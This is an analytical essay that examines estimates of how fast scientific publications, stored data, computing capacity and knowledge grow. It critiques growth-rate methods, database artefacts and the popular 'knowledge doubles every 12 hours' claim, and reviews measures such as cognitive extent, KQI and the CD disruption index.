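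Ageing cannot explain why the reference-based rates are lower in the earlier periods. One possible reason is that reference lists include books, which were already numerous in 1650, while a database of journals starts with almost no entries. A few classics that researchers still cite could also make the early literature look larger than it was.

Another difference is that the 2015 study measured a yearly flow, while the later one measured a cumulative total, which responds slowly to change. Suppose a total and its yearly additions both grow by 5% a year, and growth in the additions suddenly drops to 3%. Twenty years later, the total is still growing by about 3.8% a year. A cumulative count can therefore make a sharp change in growth look gradual or appear later than it happened.

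Bornmann and colleagues compared curves using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, so lower values are better. A single exponential scored 2,019, two segments 67, three segments −360, and both four and five segments −550. These scores are strong evidence against one constant growth rate, but they do not establish the number of periods. A single logistic curve scored 2,206, which counts against one S-curve spanning the whole record. They did not test whether growth since 1952 is approaching a ceiling.

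### Wars, industrialisation and the dates of the breaks

Price's rule has a constant growth rate, which is difficult to reconcile with a rate that varies between 2.87% and 5.62%. A defender of the rule could say that each paper still leads to further papers, but faster in some periods than in others. The defender would then need something outside the literature to explain the differences in speed, and so would concede much of the argument that inputs drive the growth.

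Bornmann and colleagues connect the segments with industrialisation, economic crises and the world wars. They made these connections after estimating the breaks, and the past 250 years contain so many wars, depressions and reforms that almost any date is close to one. Their third period, which they associate with crises and wars, begins in 1881, eight years after the start of the long depression of the 1870s and 33 years before the First World War. It ends seven years after the Second World War. They found no break in 1914, 1918 or 1929.

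The break dates also vary with the data. In the supplementary results of Bornmann and colleagues, growth changes in 1808, 1848 and 1940 in the life sciences, and in 1793, 1809, 1936 and 1943 in the physical and technical sciences. Broad forces such as industrialisation may affect fields at different times, but the choice of references alone can move a break just as far. When Bornmann and Mutz used only the references in papers from 2012, their second break moved from 1926 to 1942. The standard errors of these two estimates are about one year, which greatly understates the real uncertainty.

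Some breaks may come from the databases. A database that begins in 1800 and adds 100 papers every year contains 500 after five years, and the next 100 increase the total by 20%. Ten years later, the same addition increases it by less than 7%. A cumulative series therefore grows fast in its early years even if annual output is constant. The usable Microsoft Academic series starts in 1805, four years before the break that begins the fast-growing period of the industrial revolution. Bornmann and colleagues discarded the first five years of each series, but that removes only part of the effect.

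In the physical and technical sciences, the estimated growth rate jumps from about 3% to 25% a year between 1793 and 1809. Bornmann and colleagues asked why but did not investigate. Europe was almost continuously at war in those years, so anyone who attributes slow growth in the twentieth century to war would have to explain why growth sped up then. For 1936 to 1943, the same model gives a decline of nearly 3% a year in these fields, although a cumulative total cannot shrink. That estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and very slow growth is the more sensible reading.

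Britain allows a more direct test because its economic record is long enough to compare with its publications. Annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP) rose from 0.5% to 2.4% in 1843, and annual growth in publications fell from 5.9% to 3.7% in 1844. Bornmann and colleagues treat the closeness of these dates as a link between the two, although the changes went in opposite directions. In the 1980s, publication growth slowed four years before GDP growth did. The GDP figures also include inflation, which accounts for much of the 14.45% annual growth between 1969 and 1987. The comparison does not show that money drives publication, but it cannot rule that out either, because research spending can move differently from GDP.

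Price also mentions that when federal money began to replace private and university funds in the United States, the growth rate of publications did not change in the fields examined. This counts against the idea that the source of funding matters much to growth. It would be evidence about the effect of the amount of funding only if total spending on research had also begun to grow faster.

The years after the wars provide a better test. Under Price's rule, the literature never makes up the growth lost in wartime, whereas output that depends only on researchers and their equipment returns to its old path once their numbers do. Bornmann and Mutz report that the yearly number of cited works fell in both world wars and then recovered to about the level expected from prewar growth. Anthony van Raan had found the same in 2000. This favours the input-driven explanation, but not decisively, because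 some wartime research continued in secret, so the knowledge available to scientists may have grown while the published literature did not.

### More scientists or more papers per scientist

Output per researcher is more informative than the dates of breaks. If growth were self-driven, each scientist's output would rise in proportion to the stock of results. At 4.1% a year, the stock of publications grows about fiftyfold in 98 years, so output per scientist should have grown at least as much.

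Fanelli and Larivière (2016), in *Researchers’ Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century*, examined 760,323 papers by 41,427 researchers whose first recorded papers appeared between 1900 and 1998 and who published at least two papers in their first 15 years of activity. The number of papers carrying each researcher's name had risen, especially in recent decades, but so had the number of co-authors. After adjusting for co-authorship, they found that the individual publication rate had not increased overall and had mostly declined.

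The adjustment matters because shared authorship can raise every researcher's total without adding any papers. If five researchers each write one paper and add the other four as co-authors, each has five publications instead of one, but there are still only five papers.

Web of Science covers less of the older literature, so Fanelli and Larivière probably undercounted the output of earlier scientists. That makes a hidden increase in output per scientist less likely. Their result does not show whether a modern paper contains more than a paper from 1900 did, and it covers few careers shaped by the publishing conditions of the past decade. But it is strong evidence that the number of papers grew mainly because there were more scientists.

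Pan and colleagues found that the number of researchers grew by roughly 5 to 6% a year between 1997 and 2012. Publications in the natural sciences grew by only 3.3% a year from 1965 to 2012. The periods differ, but these figures provide no evidence that a larger literature made each researcher publish more.

### What a count includes

Part of the growth in any database comes from adding journals that already existed. Bornmann and Mutz cite Michels and Schmoch's analysis of Web of Science, which found that the number of articles rose by 34% between 2000 and 2008, but by only 17% in the categories of journals that represent real growth in science. Half of the increase was therefore a measurement artefact, and correcting for it reduces annual growth from 3.7% to 2.0%.

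The number of science journals in the database's citation reports rose from 4,655 in 1995 to 8,073 in 2010, according to *Bibliometric Indicators of Russian Journals by JCR-Science Edition, 1995-2010*. This is also growth of about 3.7% a year. If journals had stayed the same size, the added journals alone would have made the count of papers grow at that rate. Some of them were new and reflected an expansion of research, so not all of the increase is an artefact of the database's coverage.

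Database coverage can also fall behind the growth of the literature. Larsen and von Ins reported in 2010 that coverage by the Science Citation Index, one of the main parts of Web of Science, had declined, but Fanelli and Larivière found that Web of Science coverage had risen steadily in all disciplines. Database counts understate the growth of the literature when coverage falls and overstate it when coverage rises. Whether coverage is falling or rising also depends on which publications are considered part of the literature.

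Recent growth rates vary accordingly. Two of the rates in the table were calculated from yearly counts. One is based on *The Dynamic Interest in Topics within the Biomedical Scientific Community*, which reports that publications in PubMed, a biomedical database, rose from about 110,000 in 1957 to 760,000 in 2007. The other comes from *Do younger Sleeping Beauties prefer a technological prince?*, a study of papers that remain uncited for years before attracting attention.

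| Publications counted | Years | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science, all fields, yearly | 1980–2012 | 3.0% | 24 |
| Web of Science, natural sciences, yearly | 1965–2012 | 3.3% | 21 |
| Web of Science, physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science, yearly | 1990–2008 | 3.8% | 18 |
| PubMed, yearly | 1957–2007 | 3.9% | 18 |
| Four databases, cumulative | 1952–2018 | 5.1% | 14 |

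A series that looks smoothly exponential can include several years of slower growth. In physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science, the yearly number of papers grew by 5.0% a year from 1990 to 1997, by 1.1% from 1997 to 2001, and by 5.4% from 2001 to 2005. The yearly counts alone are not enough to determine whether the slowdown came from researchers' output or the database's coverage.

The unit being counted has also changed. Bornmann and Mutz point out that for at least its first hundred years, the *Philosophical Transactions* of the Royal Society consisted of letters and talks that its editor chose to print. Modern researchers submit their own papers, often with their careers in mind. They can get more publications by dividing a study into the smallest parts that a journal will accept, a practice known as salami slicing. A study published as four short papers counts four times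 as much as the same results in one long paper.

*The Science System at the Limit*, a call for restraint in publishing, attributes the rising volume to career incentives, additional publication routes, open-access journals, large public datasets and freely available analysis tools. Better data and tools can lead to more real results, but rewarding researchers for the number of papers they publish may add papers without adding results. Open-access journals that charge authors a fee also earn more when they publish more. These incentives make some inflation likely, but nobody can say how much of the growth they explain without a measure of what each paper contributes.

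Paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated papers or places on their author lists, add publications that contain no research. The number of such papers can grow quickly without much effect on the total at first. Suppose they make up 1% of yearly output and double every three years, while genuine papers grow by 4% a year. After ten years they account for about 6% of output, and total growth has averaged 4.6% a year. After twenty years they account for almost a third. An analyst who watched only the total would see a slight acceleration over the first decade and might well attribute it to better research tools.

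Recent totals show no sign of a slowdown. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, an account by a journal's editor-in-chief, reports that Web of Science and Scopus index more than 2.8 million articles a year, and that the number was 50% higher in 2024 than in 2016. That is growth of 5.2% a year, close to the rate that Bornmann and colleagues found for the whole period since 1952. Dimensions, which includes more languages and types of publication, adds about 6 million items a year, more than twice as many.

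The same editor's pharmacology journal received about 120 submissions a year between 2010 and 2012 and has received around 500 or more a year since 2022. He cites heavy investment in researchers and research centres by countries such as China and India. The increase began before submissions to arXiv surged in late 2025 and 2026.

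## Estimates of the world's data and computing capacity

Storage and computing capacity can be estimated from industry statistics on how many devices people own and what each one can do. Hilbert and López used more than 1,100 sources to inventory 60 analog and digital technologies from 1986 to 2007, including books, vinyl records, hard disks and mobile phones. For each technology, they multiplied the number of devices by the performance of one device, then added up the results.

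Hilbert and López's storage total is what all devices could hold if they were full, and their computing total is the number of instructions per second all computers could carry out if they ran constantly. For communication, however, they counted only the information that actually passed through the networks. They treated broadcasting, such as television, separately from two-way telecommunication, such as telephone calls and the internet.

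Hilbert and López converted stored and transmitted data into optimally compressed bytes, the size the content would have if compressed with the best software of 2007. Because statistics on compression are very scarce, they estimated storage and communication only for 1986, 1993, 2000 and 2007. Four data points are enough to detect a large change in the growth rate but not to tell when it happened.

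The table gives the estimates that they first published in 2011, with the growth rates that they revised a year later.

| Capacity | Level in 2007 | Growth per year, first estimate | Growth per year, revised | Doubling time at revised rate (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing | 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second | 58% | 61% | 1.5 |
| Two-way telecommunication | 6.5 × 10^19 bytes | 28% | 28% | 2.8 |
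| Storage | 2.9 × 10^20 bytes | 23% | 25% | 3.1 |
| Broadcasting | 1.9 × 10^21 bytes | 6% | 7% | 10.2 |

Small revisions to the annual growth rate make a large difference over 21 years. Computing capacity grows about 15,000-fold at 58% a year and about 22,000-fold at 61%. The computing rows leave out processors built into other equipment, such as graphics chips, car electronics and household appliances. General-purpose computers made up 41% of the computing capacity that Hilbert and López counted in 1986 but only 3% in 2007. With the other processors included, capacity grew by about 81% a year.

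*How much of the global information and communication explosion is driven by more ...* (Hilbert, 2014) gives the growth rates for each seven-year period.

| Capacity | 1986–1993 | 1993–2000 | 2000–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing | 47% | 82% | 56% |
| Two-way telecommunication | 7.7% | 24.9% | 55.7% |
| Storage | 29.1% | 19.4% | 28.2% |
| Broadcasting | 7.5% | 7.0% | 7.3% |

Only broadcasting, the slowest of the four, grew at a nearly constant rate. Telecommunication accelerated throughout, so its average growth of 28% a year is a poor guide to any single year. Part of the acceleration came from the shift from analog to digital. Digital networks carried only 20% of the traffic in 1986, and their rapid growth added little to the total while analog traffic was shrinking. After 2000 almost all traffic was digital, and faster internet connections raised the growth rate further.

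Hilbert (2015) announced estimates of storage and communication capacity up to 2014 in *Update (2015) of The World's Technological Capacity*. He describes them as extrapolations of the earlier series, so they are weak evidence on whether growth continued at the same pace after 2007.

### More devices, better devices and better compression

Hilbert uses the inventory to separate three of the causes of each year's growth: the number of devices, the hardware capacity of the average device and the effect of compression. These factors multiply, so their logarithms add up, and each factor's share of the sum is its share of the growth.

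The table compounds the three growth rates reported by Hilbert over the 21 years from 1986 to 2007. For telecommunication, growth of 28% a year gives a factor of about 178. Hilbert's totals for 1986 and 2007 give almost the same factor, about 175.

| Telecommunication, 1986–2007 | Growth per year | Factor over 21 years | Natural logarithm | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of subscriptions | 8.1% | 5.1 | 1.64 | 32% |
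| Hardware capacity per subscription | 7.1% | 4.2 | 1.44 | 28% |
| Compression | 10.4% | 8.0 | 2.08 | 40% |
| Total | 27.9% | 175 | 5.16 | 100% |

Elsewhere in the same article, Hilbert writes that compression let telecommunication hardware carry roughly three times as much information in 2007 as in 1986. The eightfold gain fits the total, whereas with a threefold gain the factors would multiply to only 65. The two figures probably differ because Hilbert and López give the threefold gain for an internet connection of fixed bandwidth, while the eightfold gain covers the whole network, including telephone lines that carried uncompressed analog calls in 1986. For digital networks alone, Hilbert's rates imply a fourfold gain.

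Storage capacity grew about 119-fold, as the number of devices rose by a factor of 2.6, hardware capacity per device by 5 and compression by 9. After 2000 the number of devices stopped growing, at 22 or 23 for every person in the world, and the hardware capacity of the average device fell by 6.9% a year. Compression contributed 38% a year, which more than made up for both.

Most of the 38% annual growth attributed to compression reflects a one-time switch from video cassettes to digital media rather than improvements in compression software. An analog picture takes up many digits when converted without compression, so a cassette counts as a large amount of storage hardware used inefficiently. Among digital devices alone, hardware contributed 33% a year between 2000 and 2007, and compression only 8.4%.

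The number of general-purpose computers grew about fivefold, and their average speed grew about 4,300-fold. (Hilbert's text gives 61% and 86% a year as the growth in the number of general-purpose and embedded computers, but in his table these are the growth rates of their capacity. The numbers of machines grew by 8% and 14% a year.) Hilbert and López left out improvements in algorithms because they had no statistics on which programs people ran. Doubling an algorithm's speed is equivalent to about a year and a half of hardware progress, so the useful work that computers could do probably grew faster than the estimates suggest.

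### What drives installed capacity

World economic output grew by 6% a year in the same period, according to Hilbert and López. The number of storage devices grew by 4.6% a year, telecommunication subscriptions by 8.1% and general-purpose computers by 8%. These are roughly the pace of the economy, as one would expect if people spent a fairly stable share of their income on devices. Capacity grew much faster because the devices improved.

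This growth is largely input-driven. Suppose people spend the same amount on storage every year and the price of a gigabyte halves every two years. The capacity they buy each year then doubles every two years, and the total installed capacity soon does too. The data already stored does not contribute to this growth. If people stopped buying disks, the total capacity would fall as old disks wore out, however much data they held.

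The inventory contains no prices, so it cannot measure this effect directly. Hilbert and López describe an alternative by James Short, Roger Bohn and Chaitanya Baru, who estimated the work done by company servers from spending on them and their performance per dollar. Applied over several decades, that method would separate the effect of larger budgets from that of falling prices. Hilbert and López say the choice of method usually depends on which records exist.

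Falling prices still need an explanation, and part of it may be that computers help engineers design their successors. The inventory allows a rough test of Kurzweil's second model, in which the growth rate of computing speed is proportional to the resources devoted to computing. If those resources are measured by the number of general-purpose computers, they almost tripled between the middle of the first seven-year period and the middle of the last.

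The growth rate of speed should have almost tripled as well. Hilbert found that average speed grew by 36% a year in the first period, 70% in the second and 42% in the third. The test is imperfect, since Kurzweil's equations refer to speed per dollar and to money spent. But the large discrepancy suggests that extra computers speed up the improvement of computers far less than proportionally, if at all.

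### Capacity, new data and use

Hilbert and López estimate that people used only 6 to 9% of the installed capacity of their general-purpose computers, based on the hours they reported using them. This share stayed within that range for two decades, so the capacity in use grew at close to the rate of installed capacity. The estimate is probably too high, because it counts a computer as fully used when someone is typing on it, even if the processor is almost idle.

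The gap is larger for the internet. If every subscription had run at its advertised speed all day, the network would have carried 13,600 exabytes in 2007 (an exabyte is 10^18 bytes). Its main lines carried about 68 exabytes, or 0.5% of that. Measuring the internet by advertised speeds therefore gives a total 200 times as large as measuring traffic, and could also give a different growth rate if advertised speeds rose faster than traffic.

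Most of the information that networks carry is also copied. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, led by Peter Lyman and Hal Varian, tried to count only original information. They estimated that television stations produced 31 million hours of original programmes in 2002, or 69 petabytes (a petabyte is a thousandth of an exabyte). Hilbert and López estimated that the world's television sets displayed about 1.1 million petabytes in 2000, some 16,000 times as much.

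The Berkeley group estimated that the world produced 2 to 3 exabytes of new information in 1999 and 5.4 exabytes in 2002, which implies growth of 22% to 39% a year. That range is too wide to show whether new information grew faster or slower than storage capacity. Originality is also a poor guide to value. Telephone calls made up 97% of the new information flowing through electronic channels, because almost every conversation is unique.

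Hilbert and López abandoned the attempt to separate new information from copies, because everything new recombines existing elements. They ask whether a rock song made of familiar chords is new. They imagine putting all the world's files on one enormous disk and compressing them together, so that every repeated film, song or paragraph is stored once and the other copies are replaced with a short instruction. The compressed size would measure unique information, and repeating the exercise a year later would measure its growth. Nobody can run such a program, and a page of random letters would still count as more information than a page of physics.

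More copies and channels do not give people more time to consume information. Hilbert and López assume that human memory and the amount that people think and speak have stayed roughly constant. They also cite a study of American homes by Russell Neuman, Yong Jin Park and Elliot Panek, who found a growing gap between the media available and the media people consume. Data volumes are also a poor measure of the supply of text for training AI models, because video takes up much more space than writing.

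### Industry estimates of the "digital universe"

The market research firm IDC publishes the best-known industry series, and the storage company EMC sponsored its early editions. Scientific American's *Data Points* reports IDC's estimate that people and machines created, captured and copied 161 exabytes of data in 2006, and its forecast of 255 exabytes for 2007. EMC (2011) announced that the total would reach 1.8 zettabytes in 2011. The 2006 and 2011 figures imply growth of about 62% a year, or a doubling every 1.4 years.

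IDC expected 255 exabytes of data to be created in 2007, including copies and data that nobody kept, whereas Hilbert and López estimated that all storage devices in existence could hold 290 exabytes. The figures are close, but the first measures a yearly flow and the second a stock. IDC also counted raw binary digits without adjusting for compression, and it followed 33 types of technology, while Hilbert and López followed 60.

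IDC's series grows so fast partly because it counts only digital data. Scientific American lists the conversion of analog pictures, television and telephone calls among the causes of the growth. In the inventory, total storage capacity grew by 28% a year between 2000 and 2007, but digital storage grew by 55% a year because its share of the total rose from 25% to 94%. The rising share alone would have made digital storage grow by about 21% a year. This part of the growth is an artefact of counting only digital data, and it could not continue once everything was digital.

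Hilbert and López published about 300 pages of sources and assumptions, so outsiders can check their work. An estimate of all the data created in a year requires at least as many assumptions, including how much each camera or phone records and how often people copy those recordings. Outsiders cannot check a published total without knowing these assumptions. EMC sold storage, so it had a commercial interest in large forecasts, although that does not make them wrong.

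Publicity for such figures can contain errors. EMC illustrated the 1.8 zettabytes as 215 million high-resolution MRI scans per day for every person in the world. With a population of about seven billion, that leaves roughly three bytes per scan. A figure of 215 scans per person would have been plausible. The mistake does not affect IDC's total, but it suggests that nobody checked the comparison before publishing it.

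EMC's headline claim was that "the world's information is more than doubling every two years", but IDC estimated the amount of data created and copied each year. That is a small change in wording, and other writers have gone further and replaced "information" with "knowledge".

### The claim that knowledge doubles every 12 hours

Leonhard (2014), in *Knowledge Doubling Every 12 Months, Soon to be Every 12 Hours*, reposts a popular version of this claim from a 2013 article. The article credits the architect and inventor Buckminster Fuller with a "Knowledge Doubling Curve", on which human knowledge doubled about every century until 1900 and every 25 years by the end of the Second World War. It puts the current average at 13 months, although its title gives 12. It also attributes to IBM the prediction that the "internet of things" (networked everyday devices) will lead to a doubling every 12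 hours.

The closest match in IBM's own publications is *The toxic terabyte* (2006), a paper that promotes the company's data storage services. It projects that within four years "the world's information base will be doubling in size every 11 hours". The next sentence makes clear that this refers to the stock of digital data. IBM gives no source or calculation for the figure and does not connect it with the internet of things. The paper mainly argues that companies keep too much data of little value, which is almost the opposite of a claim about growing knowledge.

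The projection was impossible, because a stock that doubles every 11 hours grows about 40,000-fold in a week and by a factor with 240 digits in a year. IBM projected this rate by 2010. In 2011 EMC, which had an incentive to emphasise rapid growth, gave a doubling time of just under two years, roughly 1,600 times as long.

For the earlier part of the curve, later writers cite Fuller's *Critical Path* (1981), which presents a chronology of inventions and discoveries beginning with stone tools. The chronology updates a list that a Columbia University team compiled for him in 1936. Fuller says he included the items he considered critical, so the number of entries per century depends partly on his judgement. The book also has a chart of the dates when chemists isolated the elements, a count that has to level off because only about 90 elements occur naturally.

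Fuller thought that discovery had accelerated, and he gave two examples from the 44 years between his lists. The known age of humanity had risen from 50,000 to more than 3.5 million years, and the number of known galaxies from two to more than two billion. If these numbers measured knowledge, the first would give a doubling time of about seven years and the second one of about 18 months. The doubling time therefore depends almost entirely on which measure one uses.

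Claims of this kind circulated long before 2013. In a mailing list exchange titled *Re: knowledge doubling* (Bradbury, 1999), one participant reported seeing doubling times for knowledge that ranged from 2 to 15 years, but no source for any of them. Robert Bradbury replied that he had noticed the same. As president, Bill Clinton used a figure of five years in at least two speeches, also without a source.

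BigBooster (2002), in *Knowledge Doubling Time & Singularity?*, another mailing-list message, quotes a more detailed list and credits it to a 1992 conference on teacher education. In this list, knowledge took 150 years to double between 1750 and 1900, 50 years between 1900 and 1950, and 10 years between 1950 and 1960. Each doubling time is exactly as long as its period, so these figures amount only to a claim that knowledge doubled once in each period, which looks more like somebody's judgement than a measurement. The list also gives a doubling time of five years since 1960 and a predicted one of 73 days by 2020. Since 73 days is exactly a fifth of a year, the predicted rate is five doublings a year, compared with one every five years since 1960.

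The publication record does not follow either curve. Bornmann and colleagues estimate that the stock of publications grew more slowly after 1881 than in the decades before and has not regained that earlier pace. It grew about 18-fold from 1960 to 2018, whereas knowledge doubling every five years would have grown about 3,100-fold.

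## Measures of new ideas in papers and patents

The number of papers is only a proxy for knowledge, so several groups have tried to measure ideas more directly, using the wording of titles, the structure of citations or lists of concepts. Most find that the number of ideas grows far more slowly than the number of papers, and some conclude that knowledge grows linearly, by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage. Much of that result follows from how the measures work.

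### Distinct phrases in titles

Milojević (2015), in *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, counts the different concepts in a fixed number of title phrases. A program splits titles into phrases at punctuation marks and at general words such as "study" or "method", and shortens long phrases to their last three words. It collects 10,000 phrases from one period, which takes about 3,000 articles. The number of distinct phrases among them is the cognitive extent of that period's literature. The sample size is fixed because a larger sample would contain more distinct phrases even if the literature were no broader.

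The measure is precise. Samples from the same recent year differ by only about 1%, and Milojević traced a spike in astronomy in 1963 to 46 medical articles from *The Lancet* that the database had wrongly assigned to the *Astrophysical Journal*.

She applied the method to about 440,000 articles in American physics journals, 155,000 in astronomy and 19.6 million in biomedicine. The yearly number of articles grew a hundredfold to a thousandfold, while cognitive extent grew only a few-fold. The two also did not move together. The output of physics papers fell to a fifth of its earlier level during the Second World War, but cognitive extent did not fall. In the 1970s, output stagnated while cognitive extent grew at its fastest.

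Milojević later covered all of Web of Science from 1900 to 2020 in *Quantifying the “cognitive extent” of science and how it has changed*. Cognitive extent again grew roughly linearly, and it grew fastest in 1945–51, after the end of the war, and in 1958–65, after the launch of Sputnik. Growth slowed from 2004 and stopped in some years. Physics, astronomy and biology continued to expand. Mathematics, computer science, psychology and the social sciences expanded more slowly, while chemistry, engineering, agriculture and the Earth sciences stagnated. Medicine has contracted since about 2009.

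The fast periods coincide with large increases in research funding, which fits the input-driven reading. The evidence for linear growth is weaker. In the 2015 study, Milojević identified the phases of faster and slower growth by eye. A quantity that triples in 110 years could also be growing exponentially at 1% a year. Halfway through, it would be only 13% below a straight line between the same end points, and irregular phases could easily hide that gap.

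Cognitive extent cannot exceed 10,000, so it cannot grow exponentially for long. The ceiling also slows its growth well before the count reaches 10,000. Suppose a literature uses V different phrases, all equally common. The expected number of distinct phrases in a sample of 10,000 is then about V(1 − e^(−10,000/V)). The table shows this number as V repeatedly doubles.

| Phrases in use | Expected distinct phrases in the sample | Increase |
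|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 2,450 | |
| 5,000 | 4,320 | 1,870 |
| 10,000 | 6,320 | 2,000 |
| 20,000 | 7,870 | 1,550 |
| 40,000 | 8,850 | 980 |
| 80,000 | 9,400 | 550 |

An exponentially growing vocabulary can therefore produce roughly linear growth followed by a slowdown, which is the pattern Milojević found. Real phrases are not equally common, so this shows only what could happen. In physics, she found similar trends with samples larger than 10,000 phrases, which is evidence against a strong ceiling effect there. But a sample from all of science mixes the vocabularies of every field, so it should repeat fewer phrases and be closer to the ceiling. A ceiling can slow growth but cannot reverse it, so something else must explain the contraction in medicine.

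One possible cause is a change in who writes the papers. In physics, papers with ten authors cover 85% of the whole field's territory, those with about 60 authors cover 60%, and those with more than 100 authors cover 35%. When Milojević replaced some single-author papers in a sample with papers by larger teams, the number of distinct phrases fell immediately. A growing share of large-team papers would therefore lower cognitive extent even if small teams' output stayed the same, because the more repetitive papers would displace others in a sample of fixed size. China's rising output could have the same effect, since its papers covered less territory in 2019 than those of France, Germany or the United States.

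Cognitive extent also measures the breadth of a field's concepts at one time, not the stock it has accumulated. A field that replaced a tenth of its concepts every year would show no growth, and neither would a field that measured the same quantities ever more accurately. Milojević considers linear growth plausible partly because textbooks and graduate curricula have not grown exponentially. But students have a limited number of years to study, so textbook length is a poor guide to how much is known.

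### An entropy of the citation network

Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, used citations instead of titles. They analysed 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020 and 7.6 million US patents from 1976 to 2020. For each year they calculated a knowledge quantification index (KQI), starting in 1920 for publications and 1990 for patents because earlier citations were too sparse. The number of publications grew exponentially, but for both publications and patents, a straight line fitted the index better than an exponential curve.

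The index is the entropy of an unstructured collection, meaning the average number of bits needed to identify an item in it, minus the entropy when the items form a hierarchy. *Exploring the Disproportion Between Scientific Productivity and Knowledge Amount* (Fu, Kang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with four objects. Identifying one takes 2 bits without structure and an average of 1.5 bits when related objects share part of their code, so the structure saves half a bit.

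In a citation network, the calculation begins by giving each paper a volume V. This is the number of citations it receives plus a share of the volume of every paper that cites it. A citing paper with d references passes on a fraction 1/d of its volume to each of them. For every reference in a paper, the index then adds

(V / dW) × log₂(dV′ / V)

where V′ is the volume of the cited paper and W is the number of citations in the whole network. Papers without references count as descendants of an imaginary common source with volume W.

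If every paper had only one reference, the index could not exceed the logarithm of the number of papers. The logarithm of an exponentially growing number rises by the same amount every year, so the index could grow at most linearly in the long run, whatever the papers contained.

That limit does not hold when papers have several references. A field that publishes two papers a year for 20 years has 40 papers, so the limit is log₂ 40, or 5.3 bits. The index is 2.3 bits if each paper cites one paper from the year before, in two separate chains, but 11.3 bits, more than twice the limit, if each paper cites both.

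The index can rise this far because the formula divides a paper among all the routes that lead back from it through the literature. With two references per paper, the number of routes doubles at each step, so its logarithm rises by one bit per step and the index increases with the length of the citation chains. As long as authors cite work of about the same age as before, the chains lengthen by the same amount each year, and the index again grows linearly, but for a different reason.

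The next table compares that field with one that also starts with two papers but doubles its output every year. In both, each paper cites two papers from the year before, and the citations are evenly spread.

| Years | KQI with two papers every year (bits) | KQI with output doubling every year (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.1 | 15.7 |
| 20 | 11.3 | 35.6 |
| 30 | 16.3 | 55.6 |

Both columns rise in an almost perfectly straight line, although after 30 years one field has 60 papers and the other has two billion. Real networks also contain papers without recorded references, which start new chains. This makes the index depend more on the logarithm of the network's size, which also rises linearly when the number of papers grows exponentially. As long as citing habits are stable, the straight line that Kang and colleagues found is therefore almost entirely built into the index.

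The slope depends on those habits, though it is not built in. With four references per paper instead of two, the second column would rise by about 3 bits a year instead of 2. Pan and colleagues found that reference lists have been getting longer, so the index can rise faster without any change in what scientists discover.

The group's own theory does not predict the 2024 result. Fu and colleagues derived that the index grows in proportion to W^(1/(m+1)), where m is the average number of references. By this formula, the index grows linearly only if the literature grows as a polynomial, and it accelerates if the literature grows exponentially. The derivation treats the logarithm in the index as a constant, which may be why it disagrees with the examples above. Even if the formula is right, the acceleration would be hard to see. With ten references per paper and a literature growing by 5% a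 year, the index would grow by 0.44% a year, or 56% in a century, and would stay within about 2.5% of a straight line between its end points.

The fit is also less decisive than it looks, because the method favours the straight line. Kang and colleagues fitted the straight line to the original data and the exponential to the logarithms, but judged the exponential on the original scale. They also found breaks at which the slope changed in most fields, including physics around 1954, 1976 and 2004, and suggest that these breaks create an illusion of exponential growth. But a series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, can also follow an exponential closely. In the earlier study, 40 of 311 fields, including biology and medicine, had entered a period of faster growth.

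Kang and colleagues offer evidence that does not depend on citations. They collected 61 mathematical conjectures proved since 1960 and measured the time from formulation to proof. They found no significant trend in the yearly averages and inferred that people have built up knowledge at a steady pace.

The times range from two years for the art gallery problem to 387 for the Kepler conjecture, so only a very large trend would have stood out among the 32 yearly averages. The sample also leaves out open conjectures. If new conjectures became harder, more would remain unproved, and the hardest would never enter the data. Even if the time to proof really were constant, the number of theorems would not necessarily grow linearly. If mathematicians proposed twice as many conjectures every 15 years and took 40 years to prove each one, the number of theorems would still double every 15 years.

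### The dispute over declining disruptiveness

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, who is also one of Kang's co-authors, reported that papers and patents had become less disruptive over time. They used the CD index, which classifies later papers by what they cite. Let nᵢ be the number that cite a given paper but none of its references, nⱼ the number that cite both, and nₖ the number that cite only the references. Then

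CD = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

The index is 1 if later authors cite the paper but none of the work it cites, and −1 if they always cite both.

A falling average would not necessarily mean fewer disruptive papers. If the share of disruptive papers fell by 4% a year while total output grew by 4%, scientists would publish about the same number of disruptive papers each year, and the cumulative total would grow linearly.

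In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst and colleagues attributed much of the decline to missing data. If a database has no references for a paper, then nⱼ and nₖ are both zero, and the paper scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Suppose this happens to 10% of old papers and 1% of recent ones, and all other papers average 0.02 in both periods. The overall average then falls from 0.118 to 0.030, a decline of 75% with no change in science.

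*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025) replies that the decline persists under the critics' own regression model, with independently developed measures, and relative to networks with randomly rewired citations. It also argues that the critics' dataset contains far too many papers without references, and that they were wrong to exclude every paper with a score of exactly 1. This reply makes it less likely that missing references explain the whole decline. The size of the remaining decline depends on how many papers recorded without references really had none, which someone would have to check in the original documents.

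Even with complete data, the formula would push scores towards zero as reference lists get longer. If 12 later papers cite only a given paper, 4 cite it together with its references and 84 cite only the references, the index is 0.08. If the paper had a longer reference list, so that 184 later papers cited only the references, the index would be 0.04, even though just as many papers cited the paper itself. *Citations Are Late* (2026), which compares citation measures with text-based measures, treats it as settled that the index is sensitive to citation inflation, reference counts and database coverage.

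Changes in the mix of papers could also lower the average. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of the literature, includes a study by You and colleagues of 48.6 million papers, which found average scores of about 0.05 for publications in questionable journals and 0.14 for others, and a growing share of questionable publications. This effect is probably small, since a rise in that share from zero to a tenth would lower the average only from 0.14 to 0.131. The inventory also lists a study by Singh and colleagues of 1.5 million arXiv articles, in which disruption was highest when a field was new and declined as it matured. The average could therefore fall because a smaller share of papers belongs to young fields, even if no field is less inventive than others were at the same age.

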